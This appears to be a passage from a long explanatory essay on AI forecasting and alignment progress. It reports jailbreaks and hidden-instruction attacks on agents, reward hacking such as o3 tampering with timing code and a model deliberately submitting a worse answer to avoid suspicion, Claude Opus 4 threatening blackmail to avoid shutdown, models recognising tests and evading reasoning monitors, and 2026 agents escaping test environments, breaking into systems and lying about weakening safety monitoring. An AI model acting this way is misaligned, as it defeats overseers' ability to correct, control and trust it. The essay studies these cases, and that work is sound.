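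Greater ability doesn't by itself remove the weakness. KataGo plays the board game Go far better than any human, but in 2022 researchers trained a program that beat it in most games by steering it into positions it misjudged. The program was otherwise weak enough for amateurs to beat. KataGo's developers and other researchers then trained Go programs to resist this attack, but in 2024 newly trained opponents beat those too. Developers who plan to use one AI system to monitor another should expect the monitor to have similar blind spots.

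### Jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a way of wording a request that gets a language model to do something its developers trained it to refuse. Jailbreaks show that training can produce the intended behaviour in almost every conversation and still leave exceptions that a determined person can find. They are not evidence that models have hostile aims, because a jailbroken model, unlike a misaligned one, is usually doing what its user wants.

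Developers have made these exceptions harder to find. Anthropic added separate models that screen its chatbot's inputs and outputs, and in February 2025 it invited the public to get past them. Of 339 participants, four got answers to all eight forbidden questions. In December 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute reported that it had broken the safeguards of every system it tested. But its experts needed more than seven hours to find a jailbreak that worked across a range of dangerous biological questions on one model, compared with about ten minutes on a model released six months earlier. Seven hours will stop a casual user but not a patient group, which can share a jailbreak once it finds one.

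The problem grows when a model acts on a person's behalf, because it then reads web pages and emails written by strangers, who can hide instructions that the model may follow. Programmers solved a similar problem in databases by separating commands from data, although many still neglect to do so. A language model reads both as one stream of text, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that there may never be a complete fix.

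Some researchers have returned to the 1970s remedy of trying to build security into the design. In CaMeL, a system that Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich researchers described in 2025, a model plans the task from the user's request alone. Ordinary software then limits where outside information may go, so hidden instructions can't change the plan. CaMeL completed 77% of a standard set of tasks, compared with 84% for an unprotected system. It is much stronger than most earlier defences because its protection doesn't depend on the model resisting hidden instructions. But it assumes that the planning model is trying to do what the user asked.

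## Artificial intelligence research: forecasts of difficulty since 1956

AI researchers have often misjudged how hard their problems are, in both directions. For half a century, the best-known forecasts of when machines would see, reason and drive were decades too early. In the past ten years or so, AI has more often succeeded at games, exams and research mathematics sooner than forecasters expected. People who argue about alignment are also forecasting difficulty in AI, so this record is more directly relevant to them than the record of boilers or dams.

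### Two summers

The phrase "artificial intelligence" comes from a funding request, *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*. McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) asked for money to bring ten men together for two months in 1956. The group would look for ways to make machines use language, form concepts, solve problems that only people could solve, and improve themselves. They expected "a significant advance" on at least one of these by the end of the summer.

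The Dartmouth proposal was more modest than its reputation, since it predicted a significant advance on at least one of four problems, not a solution to all of them. Its worse misjudgement was about computing power. It allowed that existing machines might be too slow to imitate much of the brain, but said the main obstacle was "our inability to write programs taking full advantage of what we have". An IBM 704, one of the fastest computers of 1956, could do about 12,000 additions a second. Training GPT-3, a language model from 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ operations, which would have taken that machine some 800 billion years. Better programs need less computing, but nobody has found one for general conversation that would have run on a 1956 computer.

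Ten years later, Papert (1966), in *The Summer Vision Project*, assigned MIT's summer workers to build a large part of a system that could see. In July they would work on picking out balls, bricks and cylinders against a plain background. In August they would move on to cigarette packets with writing on them, and then to tools and cups. The final goal was a program that could name the objects in a picture. Minsky and Papert (1970) still included the vision project in their *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T.*, written in December of that year. Programs could not reliably name everyday objects in ordinary photographs until the 2010s.

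Papert chose vision partly because he could divide it into parts for different people to work on, which also helped make Apollo manageable. But he could not know whether he had the right parts. People recognise a cup without effort or knowing how they do it, so they tend to assume there is little to explain. The roboticist Hans Moravec later observed that computers could match adults at intelligence tests far more easily than they could match a one-year-old at seeing and moving.

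### Simon, Minsky and the forecasts people remember

In a 1957 speech written with Allen Newell, Herbert Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would become world chess champion, prove an important new theorem, and write music that critics valued, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints these predictions. Simon warned that successful programs of the kind he had in mind were "still very few".

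IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. According to *A Prediction Ahead of its Time*, Simon noted that his chess forecast had been off by a factor of four. His forecast that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem took longer to come true. Computers checked the many cases in the 1976 proof of the four colour theorem, but mathematicians supplied the ideas.

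Marvin Minsky, one of the Dartmouth proposers, wrote in 1967 that the problem of artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, although Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* notes that he later disputed the quotation.

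These forecasts are famous because they were bold and wrong. AI Impacts' *Guide to pages on AI timeline predictions* lists a 1970s survey in which 67 AI and computer science researchers were "not especially optimistic", and most did not expect human-level AI by 2014. So the field as a whole was less overconfident than its most quoted members. A longer list from Keenable contains 44 missed predictions by 30 people, but it leaves out predictions that came true, so it can't show how often forecasters miss.

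### Self-driving cars

In 1995 two researchers from Carnegie Mellon University crossed the United States in a minivan that steered itself for 2,797 of 2,849 miles, or 98% of the way, while they worked the pedals. Most of the work still lay in handling the remaining 2%. The researchers had to steer for about one mile in every 55. Not every lapse in steering would have caused a crash, but American drivers travel roughly half a million miles for each crash reported to the police.

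Carmakers nevertheless promised quick results. In 2013 Carlos Ghosn said Nissan would sell self-driving cars by 2020. In 2016 Mark Fields said Ford would have cars without steering wheels or pedals in a ride-hailing service by 2021. In 2019 Elon Musk said more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road the following year. None of this happened on time, and in 2022 Ford shut down Argo AI, the company it had backed to build the technology. Like the planners of bridges and tunnels, these men had investors to impress, so their public dates may not have been their best guesses.

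Driverless taxis did eventually arrive. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. CFi.CN's *Waymo开放青少年Robotaxi服务 家庭用户成增长关键* (2026) reports that Waymo now provides more than 500,000 paid rides a week in 15 cities, up from about 50,000 in May 2024.

*Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) gives a more detailed picture from the state regulator's data. Waymo reported 6 collisions per million miles in California from July to September, counting even the slightest contact, its lowest rate in the seven quarters on record. Its staff still gave a car remote help about four times per hundred rides. Earlier in the year, Waymo had kept its cars off freeways for more than two months. Both the people who called driverless taxis a fantasy and those who expected them everywhere by 2021 were wrong.

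### Problems that AI solved early

For decades, Go was the standard example of a game too subtle for computers. In 1997, soon after Deep Blue's victory, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the New York Times that it might take a hundred years or more for a computer to beat people at Go. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the best Go programs, guessed it would take ten years. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, in March 2016. Even Coulom, an expert on computer Go, had overestimated the time needed by a factor of about five.

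Forecasters also underestimated how quickly AI would improve at competition mathematics. In 2021 the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts for MATH, a set of problems from school competitions. The forecasters expected the best AI to score about 13% by mid-2022 and 52% by 2025. It reached 50% in 2022.

Bigger surprises followed in 2026. ARC-AGI-3 is a test made up of small games whose rules the player has to work out. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March, people could solve every game, but the best AI models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models.

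In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. According to Live Science, about 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to prove that the equations can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

A result from October corrected a judgement about difficulty itself. Suppose someone has a list of n numbers and wants to know whether any three of them add up to zero. A simple method takes about n² steps. Under the 3SUM hypothesis, no method could lower that exponent, and since the 1990s theorists had relied on it to argue that many other problems were hard too. Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published a method with an exponent of 1.9992, having simplified and strengthened a proof that an internal Anthropic model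 produced. For a million numbers the saving is a factor of

1,000,000^(2 − 1.9992) ≈ 1.011,

or about 1%, before counting any extra overhead. That is useless in practice, but the experts had believed that even this was out of reach.

On 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another of the seven Millennium Prize Problems by the end of the year. Events given a 10% chance should happen one time in ten, so this forecast may have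 been reasonable.

Williams also describes a disagreement about what the proof means. Yudkowsky called the Riemann hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI", a result that people had named in advance as a warning sign. Williams answers that AI's ability may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming, so an AI might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

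### Pinker's doubts about progress

Steven Pinker, who trusts engineers to make AI safe, has also doubted how far it would advance. Alexander reviews Pinker's predictions in an open letter. In 2022 they joined an online debate about language models that could not say how many trophies were on a table after someone put down two and then added one. Alexander predicted that larger models would stop making such mistakes, and Pinker guessed that they would not. In 2023 Pinker noted that a chatbot had failed to infer that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and he doubted that the technology would "improve exponentially". Later models answered such questions easily.

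Pinker's specific examples failed, although Alexander was writing as an opponent and chose the quotations, and "exponentially" is too vague to score. Pinker had noticed real errors and treated them as signs of a permanent limit, much as Simon Newcomb did when he calculated that a flying machine would be too heavy. Alexander accepts that progress will level off at some point, but sees no good argument for expecting this at human level or any other particular point.

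This history weakens Pinker's claim that AI will not become capable enough for testing to matter so much, but it does not refute his claim that engineers test machines before they rely on them.

### Studies of AI forecasts

Anecdotes can support either side, so several researchers have collected forecasts systematically. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) examined 95 predictions of when AI would match people. Predictions by people they classed as experts often differed by 50 years or more, and 21 of 62 put the date 16 to 25 years ahead. Cynics suggest that this is soon enough to attract attention but late enough that the forecaster will have retired. Armstrong and Sotala also tested a theory that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. The data did not support it, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the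 forecaster's expected death.

Armstrong and Sotala's most widely repeated finding was that experts predicted much the same dates as everyone else, but it rested on a spreadsheet mistake. Grace (2016) showed in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the column they had read as "expert" apparently recorded how each person had arrived at a prediction. Some people, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil, were in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed, and Armstrong sorted the data again. Among researchers trying to build human-level AI, 54% of predictions were for dates 10 to 25 years away, compared with 27% among other AI researchers. The data are sparse, but they fit the planning fallacy, since the people working on the project were the most optimistic about it.

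AI researchers' forecasts have been unstable. In a 2022 survey, their combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2060. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reported that a survey a year later moved the date to 2047. A 13-year shift in one year suggests that the earlier estimate was not well grounded, and the later one may not be either.

Tournaments give better evidence because forecasters commit to probabilities and someone later scores them. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts from 169 superforecasters and specialists in AI or other relevant fields. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group assigned to the AI results that occurred.

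| What AI achieved | Specialists' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| The score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| The score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

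All four results depended on the same rapid improvement in language models, so they are closer to one surprise than four. The forecasters were too optimistic about green technology, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. Specialists expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50.

Other reviews also find errors in both directions. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, found that users of the forecasting site Metaculus had underestimated AI's progress on benchmarks but overestimated the growth of computing power and the number of research papers. Forecasts for 2025 alone were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast was close on four tests and 20 points too low on a fifth, which measured hacking skill. But those forecasts covered only one year,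 and people who predict how hard alignment will be are usually looking further ahead.

Predictions about AI in the workplace still tend to be too early. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals still train radiologists. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) has settled five prominent forecasts and grades four as misses, including Hinton's. The only success was a predicted gold medal in mathematics. Five forecasts chosen for their prominence are weak evidence, but the same split appears in the longer history.

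### Capability early, safety late

AI tends to improve fastest where a computer can check the answer. A program can play millions of games of Go against itself and learn from who won. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is 17 million lines long in Lean, a language in which software can check every step, and independent mathematicians confirmed it within a day. Computers can't check answers this way in most of medicine, or for the rare events that matter most in driving.

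This pattern is easy to see in hindsight and has exceptions. A computer can check who won a chess game, for example, yet Simon's chess forecast was 30 years too early. Early forecasters also had far slower machines. Still, the pattern gives a reason to expect AI's abilities and its safety to advance at different rates. Many abilities can be measured with tests, whereas safety depends on rare failures and on behaviour that people may be unable to judge.

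Suppose a company expects to build a dangerously capable system in 20 years and to need 15 years to make it safe, which leaves five to spare. If the system takes half as long as expected and the safety work takes 50% longer, neither of which would be a large error by the standards of this field, the system arrives after 10 years and the safety work is finished after 22.5.

An optimist can reply that the same record is a reason to doubt people who are sure alignment will fail. Hut was a distinguished scientist with good reasons to think Go was out of reach, and a pessimist's list of unsolved problems may look as dated in ten years as his forecast does now. This is a fair answer to confident pessimism, but it doesn't support confident optimism. Readers also can't settle the matter by trusting whoever has forecast best so far, because in the 2022 tournament the Forecasting Research Institute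 found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the short-term questions and their views on the long-term risks.

### P vs. NP

Armstrong and Sotala separated problems that yield to "grind", meaning steady work and money, from those that need an insight. They thought people could forecast grind fairly well but insight hardly at all. Their examples of problems needing insight were the Riemann hypothesis and P vs. NP, and they added that the age of the Riemann hypothesis suggested it would probably not be solved soon.

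P vs. NP was still open on 3 December 2026, according to Quanta Magazine. Nearly all experts expect that P and NP differ, meaning that some problems are harder to solve than to check, but they disagree about how soon the question will be settled. Scott Aaronson and Lance Fortnow have both studied it for decades. Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, wrote on 25 November, after a run of AI results in his field, that for the first time he felt a proof was not far off. Fortnow, who wrote *Fifty Years of P vs. NP and the Possibility of the Impossible*, has seen the same results but knows of no good approach, and he stands by an old prediction: "I won't see a proof in my lifetime by man or machine."

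Olah's scale places P vs. NP beyond Apollo, which made sense when money could not reliably buy a proof. But OpenAI's agents needed less than four days for Navier–Stokes. If Aaronson is right, a company may soon be able to solve a problem "as hard as P vs. NP" by paying for enough computing, and people who place alignment at that level will have to explain what they mean by the comparison.

Nobody yet understands the 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis as a whole. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Mathematicians can still accept the result because Riemann stated exactly what had to be proved and software can check the steps. Nobody has stated the alignment problem that precisely, so if ten thousand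 agents produced a solution, their developers would have no comparable way to check it.

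## Language models: which alignment problems proved easier or harder than expected

Researchers can now check some of the predictions people made about alignment long before chatbots existed. Getting a machine to understand what people mean once looked very hard, but developers largely achieved it just by training models to predict text. Reward hacking, which researchers had clearly described by 2016, is still a problem for developers ten years later.

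### Expectations before language models

Many of the best-known warnings date from 2005 to 2008. Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, summarises the scenario: an AI would rapidly improve itself, and whatever values people had tried to program into it would come out warped beyond recognition. In 2007 Yudkowsky illustrated a related difficulty with a story about a wishing machine. Someone wishes for their mother to be out of a burning building, and the machine blows up the building, which throws her body clear. The wish didn't specify that she should be alive, and nobody could finish a list of everything a wish leaves out.

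AI research in the following decade gave little reason to expect an easy way to teach AI human values. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from 2017, learned by playing millions of games against itself, which could not have taught it what people care about. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* notes that in 2019 Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Yann LeCun were still debating whether AI could ever understand human values.

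Language models learn from human writing, which is full of judgements about what is kind, unfair or dangerous, so nobody had to list those judgements by hand. If someone describes the wishing machine's rescue to a current model and asks whether it granted the wish, the model will explain what went wrong.

### Barnett's argument and the reply

In October 2023 Matthew Barnett, later a founder of Mechanize, argued that GPT-4 should have made the pessimists more hopeful about alignment. He granted that they had always expected a superintelligence to understand people. But Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleagues had considered it a serious obstacle that nobody could write a function for human values, meaning a procedure that takes a description of any outcome and returns roughly the verdict a person would give. GPT-4 could judge most outcomes about as well as an ordinary person, and programmers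 could call it from other software. Barnett concluded that such a function now more or less existed, in a system weak enough to experiment on safely, but he did not claim that this solved alignment.

Yudkowsky and his colleague Rob Bensinger replied that they had never doubted an AI could understand what people wanted. They thought the difficulty was getting it to act on that understanding, as Bensinger had argued in a 2013 essay called *The genie knows, but doesn't care*. They read the wishing machine as a lesson about how much information a wish contains, and held that a clever enough AI could certainly learn that information.

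Barnett seems right that some older writings treat specifying human values as a hard problem in itself, and solving it has been useful. As Transformer points out, Anthropic can guide a model with written principles only because the model already understands words such as "harmless".

But a function that judges ordinary outcomes well may fail once a training process starts searching for outcomes it rates highly. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this at OpenAI in 2022. They let one large model stand in for human opinion, trained smaller models to imitate its ratings, and then selected answers that the imitations liked. When they picked the best of many answers, the true rating followed roughly

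d × (α − β × d),

where d measures how far the selection had moved the answers away from the model's usual ones, and α and β are constants that fit the data. The true rating climbs until d reaches α/2β and then falls, even though the imitation's rating keeps rising. Larger imitations did better, which supports Barnett, but enough optimisation spoiled the results with those too.

Barnett's co-founders share his frustration. *Mechanize Work's essay on unfalsifiable doom* complains that "there is no standard argument to respond to" and responds to Yudkowsky and Soares's book as the closest thing to one. The complaint is fair where people reinterpret old predictions afterwards. MIRI's current position is at least clear. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) holds that a superintelligence is "very likely to pursue the wrong goals". However, a well-behaved chatbot can't refute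 this prediction, because it concerns far more capable systems.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking shows how a model can understand a request and still not carry it out. The problem is older than chatbots. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The program drove in circles without ever finishing the race, hitting the same few targets as they reappeared, and scored about 20% more than human players.

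Cheating increased from 2024, as developers relied much more on reinforcement learning with tasks that software can grade. One might have expected the problem to fade as models learned what people want, since that program had no concept of a race. In June 2025 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reported that OpenAI's o3 had cheated in 39 of 128 attempts at a set of research tasks, for instance by tampering with the code that timed its program. When METR then asked o3 ten times whether the user had wanted this kind of behaviour, it answered no every time.

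Developers have had more success limiting the side effects of cheating than preventing the cheating itself. Anthropic researchers found in 2025 that a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks also became more likely to fake good behaviour and sabotage safety research. They largely prevented this wider misbehaviour, though not the cheating, by telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that exercise, a method called inoculation prompting.

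Newer models still cheat, and *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) collects recent examples. METR detected more cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. Anthropic's Claude Mythos once obtained a task's correct answers without permission and submitted a deliberately worse solution, reasoning that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Developers have limited the damage from reward hacking, but the underlying problem has persisted as models have improved.

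### OpenAI's Superalignment team

Kraus recounts that on 1 April 2022, in a post that was ostensibly a joke, Yudkowsky wrote that "humanity isn't going to solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard". In July 2023, OpenAI announced that it would try to solve the core technical problems of aligning a superintelligence within four years. It set up a team called Superalignment under its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike, and promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then.

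The team lasted ten months. Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune, citing people familiar with the team, reported that it never received the promised fifth.

The effort collapsed before technical problems could stop it, so it provides little evidence about whether four years would have been enough. It does support the second half of Yudkowsky's prediction, because a company with plenty of money and a public deadline still gave the work a lower priority than its products.

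### Leike's evidence from 2025

Leike became more hopeful after joining Anthropic. His *Alignment is not solved*, from January 2026, calls the problem increasingly solvable, although in early 2025 he had been nervous enough to write an internal memo about it. Reinforcement learning was producing models that lied, tampered with tests and, in staged scenarios, blackmailed people. In one of Anthropic's scenarios, a model managing a fictional company's email learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair in 96% of runs.

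By the end of the year Leike thought his memo had aged badly. His main evidence comes from automated auditing, in which researchers give one model, the auditor, a scenario such as a shopping assistant on the dark web. The auditor tries to get the model under test to misbehave, and a third model grades the conversation. On this measure Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, did much better than the models Anthropic had released in May, and Opus 4.5, released in November, did better still. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached about the same level.

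To stop behaviour like the blackmail, Anthropic added some training examples and scenarios aimed at it, and from Sonnet 4.5 onwards the rate in its tests fell to practically zero. This simple fix took months and required no new theory. It is the best example so far of developers fixing an alignment problem as it arose.

*Alignment is not solved* calls the audits "very imperfect" but the best measure available, and says that other tests and users' impressions agree with their results. Language models do both the auditing and the grading, so faults they can't recognise go uncounted. A model might also behave well only because it recognises the audit. To estimate how much this mattered, Anthropic's researchers examined the internals of Opus 4.5, traced much of the recognition to one set of training data, and removed that data. The finished model recognised tests less often and misbehaved less.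 If its good behaviour had depended on recognising tests, one would expect it to have misbehaved more, although other changes in its training could have hidden such an effect. Leike concluded that evaluation awareness played a minor part in the improvement.

Leike is less optimistic about work that people can't readily grade, such as judging whether a research idea is promising. His team spent much of 2025 on scalable oversight for difficult tasks of this kind and made little progress. They don't really know why, but their best guess is that the tasks for which they have reliable answers don't benefit from step-by-step reasoning, so their techniques have nothing to improve. Leike says researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode", because people can read and understand what today's models produce. He hopes AI systems will do much of the harder research.

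### Hubinger's three threat models

Evan Hubinger, who also works at Anthropic, had the same evidence. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, published two months before Leike's essay, he wrote that current models are fairly well aligned, but argued that developers have not yet faced the parts of the problem that people expected to be hard.

One alignment problem is overseeing a system smarter than its overseers. When people can read a transcript and see what went wrong, they can correct the problem and try again. Models now produce transcripts so long that people need AI help to get through them, but Hubinger thinks people could still understand the contents and that the difficulty is only the length.

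The other is making sure a model behaves well for the right reasons, so that it keeps behaving well where nobody can check. In early 2024 Hubinger described three ways this could go wrong and estimated the probability that each would become catastrophic.

| How a model could become misaligned | Probability of catastrophe, early 2024 | Hubinger's view in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to predict text produces a misaligned agent by itself | 5–10% | Looks increasingly unlikely, now 1–5% |
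| Reinforcement learning brings out a misaligned character | 10–15% | Has happened, but only in forms that are easy to detect |
| Long tasks in the real world train a model to seek power | 20–25% | Hardly encountered yet, and still the most worrying |

The evidence so far has reassured Hubinger mostly about the danger he already considered least likely. Suppose the three are independent, which is a crude assumption. The 2024 figures then give a combined risk of between

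1 − 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80 ≈ 32% and 1 − 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.75 ≈ 43%.

Putting in the new figure for text prediction lowers both ends by only about three percentage points.

Hubinger worries about misaligned characters because a model trained on human writing can imitate many kinds of character, including many kinds of AI. A weak model imitates a superintelligence badly, so training discards that character and favours cruder ones. He thinks the blackmailing models resembled fictional AI villains, and they were easy to catch because they wrote their plans down. As models improve, training may favour characters based on how a real superintelligence would act, and a misaligned character of that kind would hide its aims much better.

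The argument about long tasks is that companies would pay a great deal for a model that could run a business for years. Training a model to do this would reward it for gathering money and influence and for avoiding shutdown, because these help with nearly any long-term goal. After enough such training, the model may have stable goals of its own. It would then have a reason to behave well during training, to keep those goals from being changed. Because its good behaviour would earn full reward, training would no longer correct its goals towards what developers wanted. Hubinger pointed to Vending-Bench, a test in which a model runs a simulated vending machine business, as a sign of where training was heading.

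Leike and Hubinger agree on most of the facts. Leike puts more weight on how quickly simple remedies worked, and Hubinger on the fact that they worked because people could see the misbehaviour. Once people can no longer see it, Hubinger expects developers to need a training method that they trust before they use it. They could gain some of that trust from "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately give a known flaw to test whether a method removes it. Needing a method to work the first time is the pessimists' "first critical try" problem, and model organisms are an optimist's plan for solving it. The plan's success depends on how closely the planted flaws resemble real ones.

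### Reward-seeking in o3

A July 2026 study by Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the safety laboratory Apollo Research, tested how reinforcement learning affects a model's reasons for behaving well. They used versions of o3 saved at different stages of one training run that included no safety training. They wanted to know whether the model was doing what its developers intended or whatever it expected the grader, the software that scores its answers, to reward. The two usually coincide, so the researchers had to separate them.

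They did this by changing what the model believed. They trained one copy on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers in which the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership values honesty. They trained another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. They then gave each copy a task it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

The late version of o3 broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version the figures were 40% and 24%. The belief about the grader therefore multiplied the late version's odds of breaking the promise by

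(0.87 ÷ 0.13) ÷ (0.09 ÷ 0.91) ≈ 68,

and the early version's by only about 2.

To check whether later versions had simply absorbed the documents better, the researchers repeated the experiment with trivial choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks, and set various authorities against one another. Across 14 sets of coding tests, later versions increasingly sided with the grader against users and developers. Their responses to conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little, though better absorption of the documents should have changed those too.

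The results cover one model and mostly programming tasks. The late version broke its promise about as often before it read any documents, so the invented memos didn't make it less honest, but they showed that it would be honest if it thought honesty would be rewarded.

The training run in this experiment included no safety methods, so none failed, whereas Leike's audits concern finished models. But Højmark and colleagues give a reason to doubt the usual remedy of finding bad behaviour and training against it. A model that correctly guesses what the grader will reward gets as much reward as one that does what its developers intend. Further training can't distinguish between the two, and may only make the first model better at guessing.

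### Models that recognise tests

In March 2024 an Anthropic employee described asking Claude 3 Opus to find a sentence about pizza toppings buried in unrelated documents. The model found it and added that someone had probably put it there to test whether it was paying attention. This was a curiosity at the time, but by September 2025 Claude Sonnet 4.5 was commenting on being tested in about 13% of automated audits.

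Models don't always put such thoughts into words. Højmark and colleagues report that a monitor reading Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including cases where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. Some models also recognised when they were being tested for reward-seeking and chose the answer they thought would look best.

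OpenAI's latest safety results show the same difficulty. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in November 2026, it reported that they did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of its alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. But in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle, such as a missing file, that had blocked their work. OpenAI added instructions to its coding agent that substantially reduce these omissions, so this looks like another fault fixed soon after it appeared.

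But the system card, OpenAI's safety report on the models, also found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing when it was being evaluated. In some tests, it was better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Here a method weakened as models improved, which makes the good scores harder to interpret. Anthropic's success with Opus 4.5 suggests that developers can reduce evaluation awareness when they find its source, but they have to do this again for every new model, and more capable models have more ways to spot a test.

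### The incidents and pauses of 2026

In the summer of 2026, models also misbehaved outside staged tests. Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleague Duncan Sabien describe these events in *One Year Closer*, published on 16 September, the first anniversary of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They recount that OpenAI's agents began escaping from their test environments in May, were active on the internet at large scale in June, and broke into other companies' systems in July. Large groups of agents had worked together to cheat on tasks and to obtain resources and internet access. Anthropic had a similar incident in which an agent manipulated people. OpenAI gave a partial account at the end of July, but outsiders did not learn until August how much worse the events had been.

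OpenAI's own disclosures support much of the account given by Yudkowsky and Soares, who have campaigned against building such systems and so have reason to emphasize the alarming parts. By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune. ABC News reported two more, in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring, and one of them then falsely denied it. OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation.

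Hubinger expected models to gather resources if training had given them long-term goals. But an agent trying only to finish its task may also look for more computing power, so the incidents don't establish that his most worrying scenario has begun. They are better evidence about reward hacking, which in this case affected other people's computers.

OpenAI responded by slowing down. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, cites the break-in at Hugging Face and early signs that its upcoming model Astra might reach the highest level of hacking ability in the company's risk framework. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. Less than five weeks later, a research model gained limited access to the internet, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating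 its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes the new safeguards. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, OpenAI's strongest models continually probe the barriers for weaknesses, and a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. An optimist can point out that the company found faults, stopped work and rebuilt its defences, as iteration is supposed to work. But the September lapse came just after a pause OpenAI had called to strengthen its safeguards. The new barriers also contain misbehaving models without making them behave better, so they would matter less if developers had solved the underlying alignment problem.

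OpenAI now wants safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally this would amount to a safety case, a structured argument from evidence of the kind regulators expect in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, admits that matching the rigour of those industries is difficult, because each new level of ability brings complexity that nobody designed. AI developers would have to predict what a training run will produce before they have seen it, whereas an aircraft maker can calculate where a wing will bend.

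### What researchers think now

Surveys of AI researchers have not kept up with these events. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a late-2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences or journals. Respondents asked about alignment read Russell's argument, condensed to "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want", and rated how hard the problem is "compared to other problems in AI". In total, 57% rated it harder, with 36% choosing "harder" and 21% "much harder".

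The survey's wording describes a machine that takes requests too literally, which is the problem language models have done most to reduce. Someone who answered "harder" may have been thinking of that kind of machine, and the summary did not mention models that recognise when they are being tested. Many respondents may not have thought much about alignment. In a smaller survey of 111 AI experts, most of them academics, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that only 47% knew the alignment problem "well" or "fairly well".

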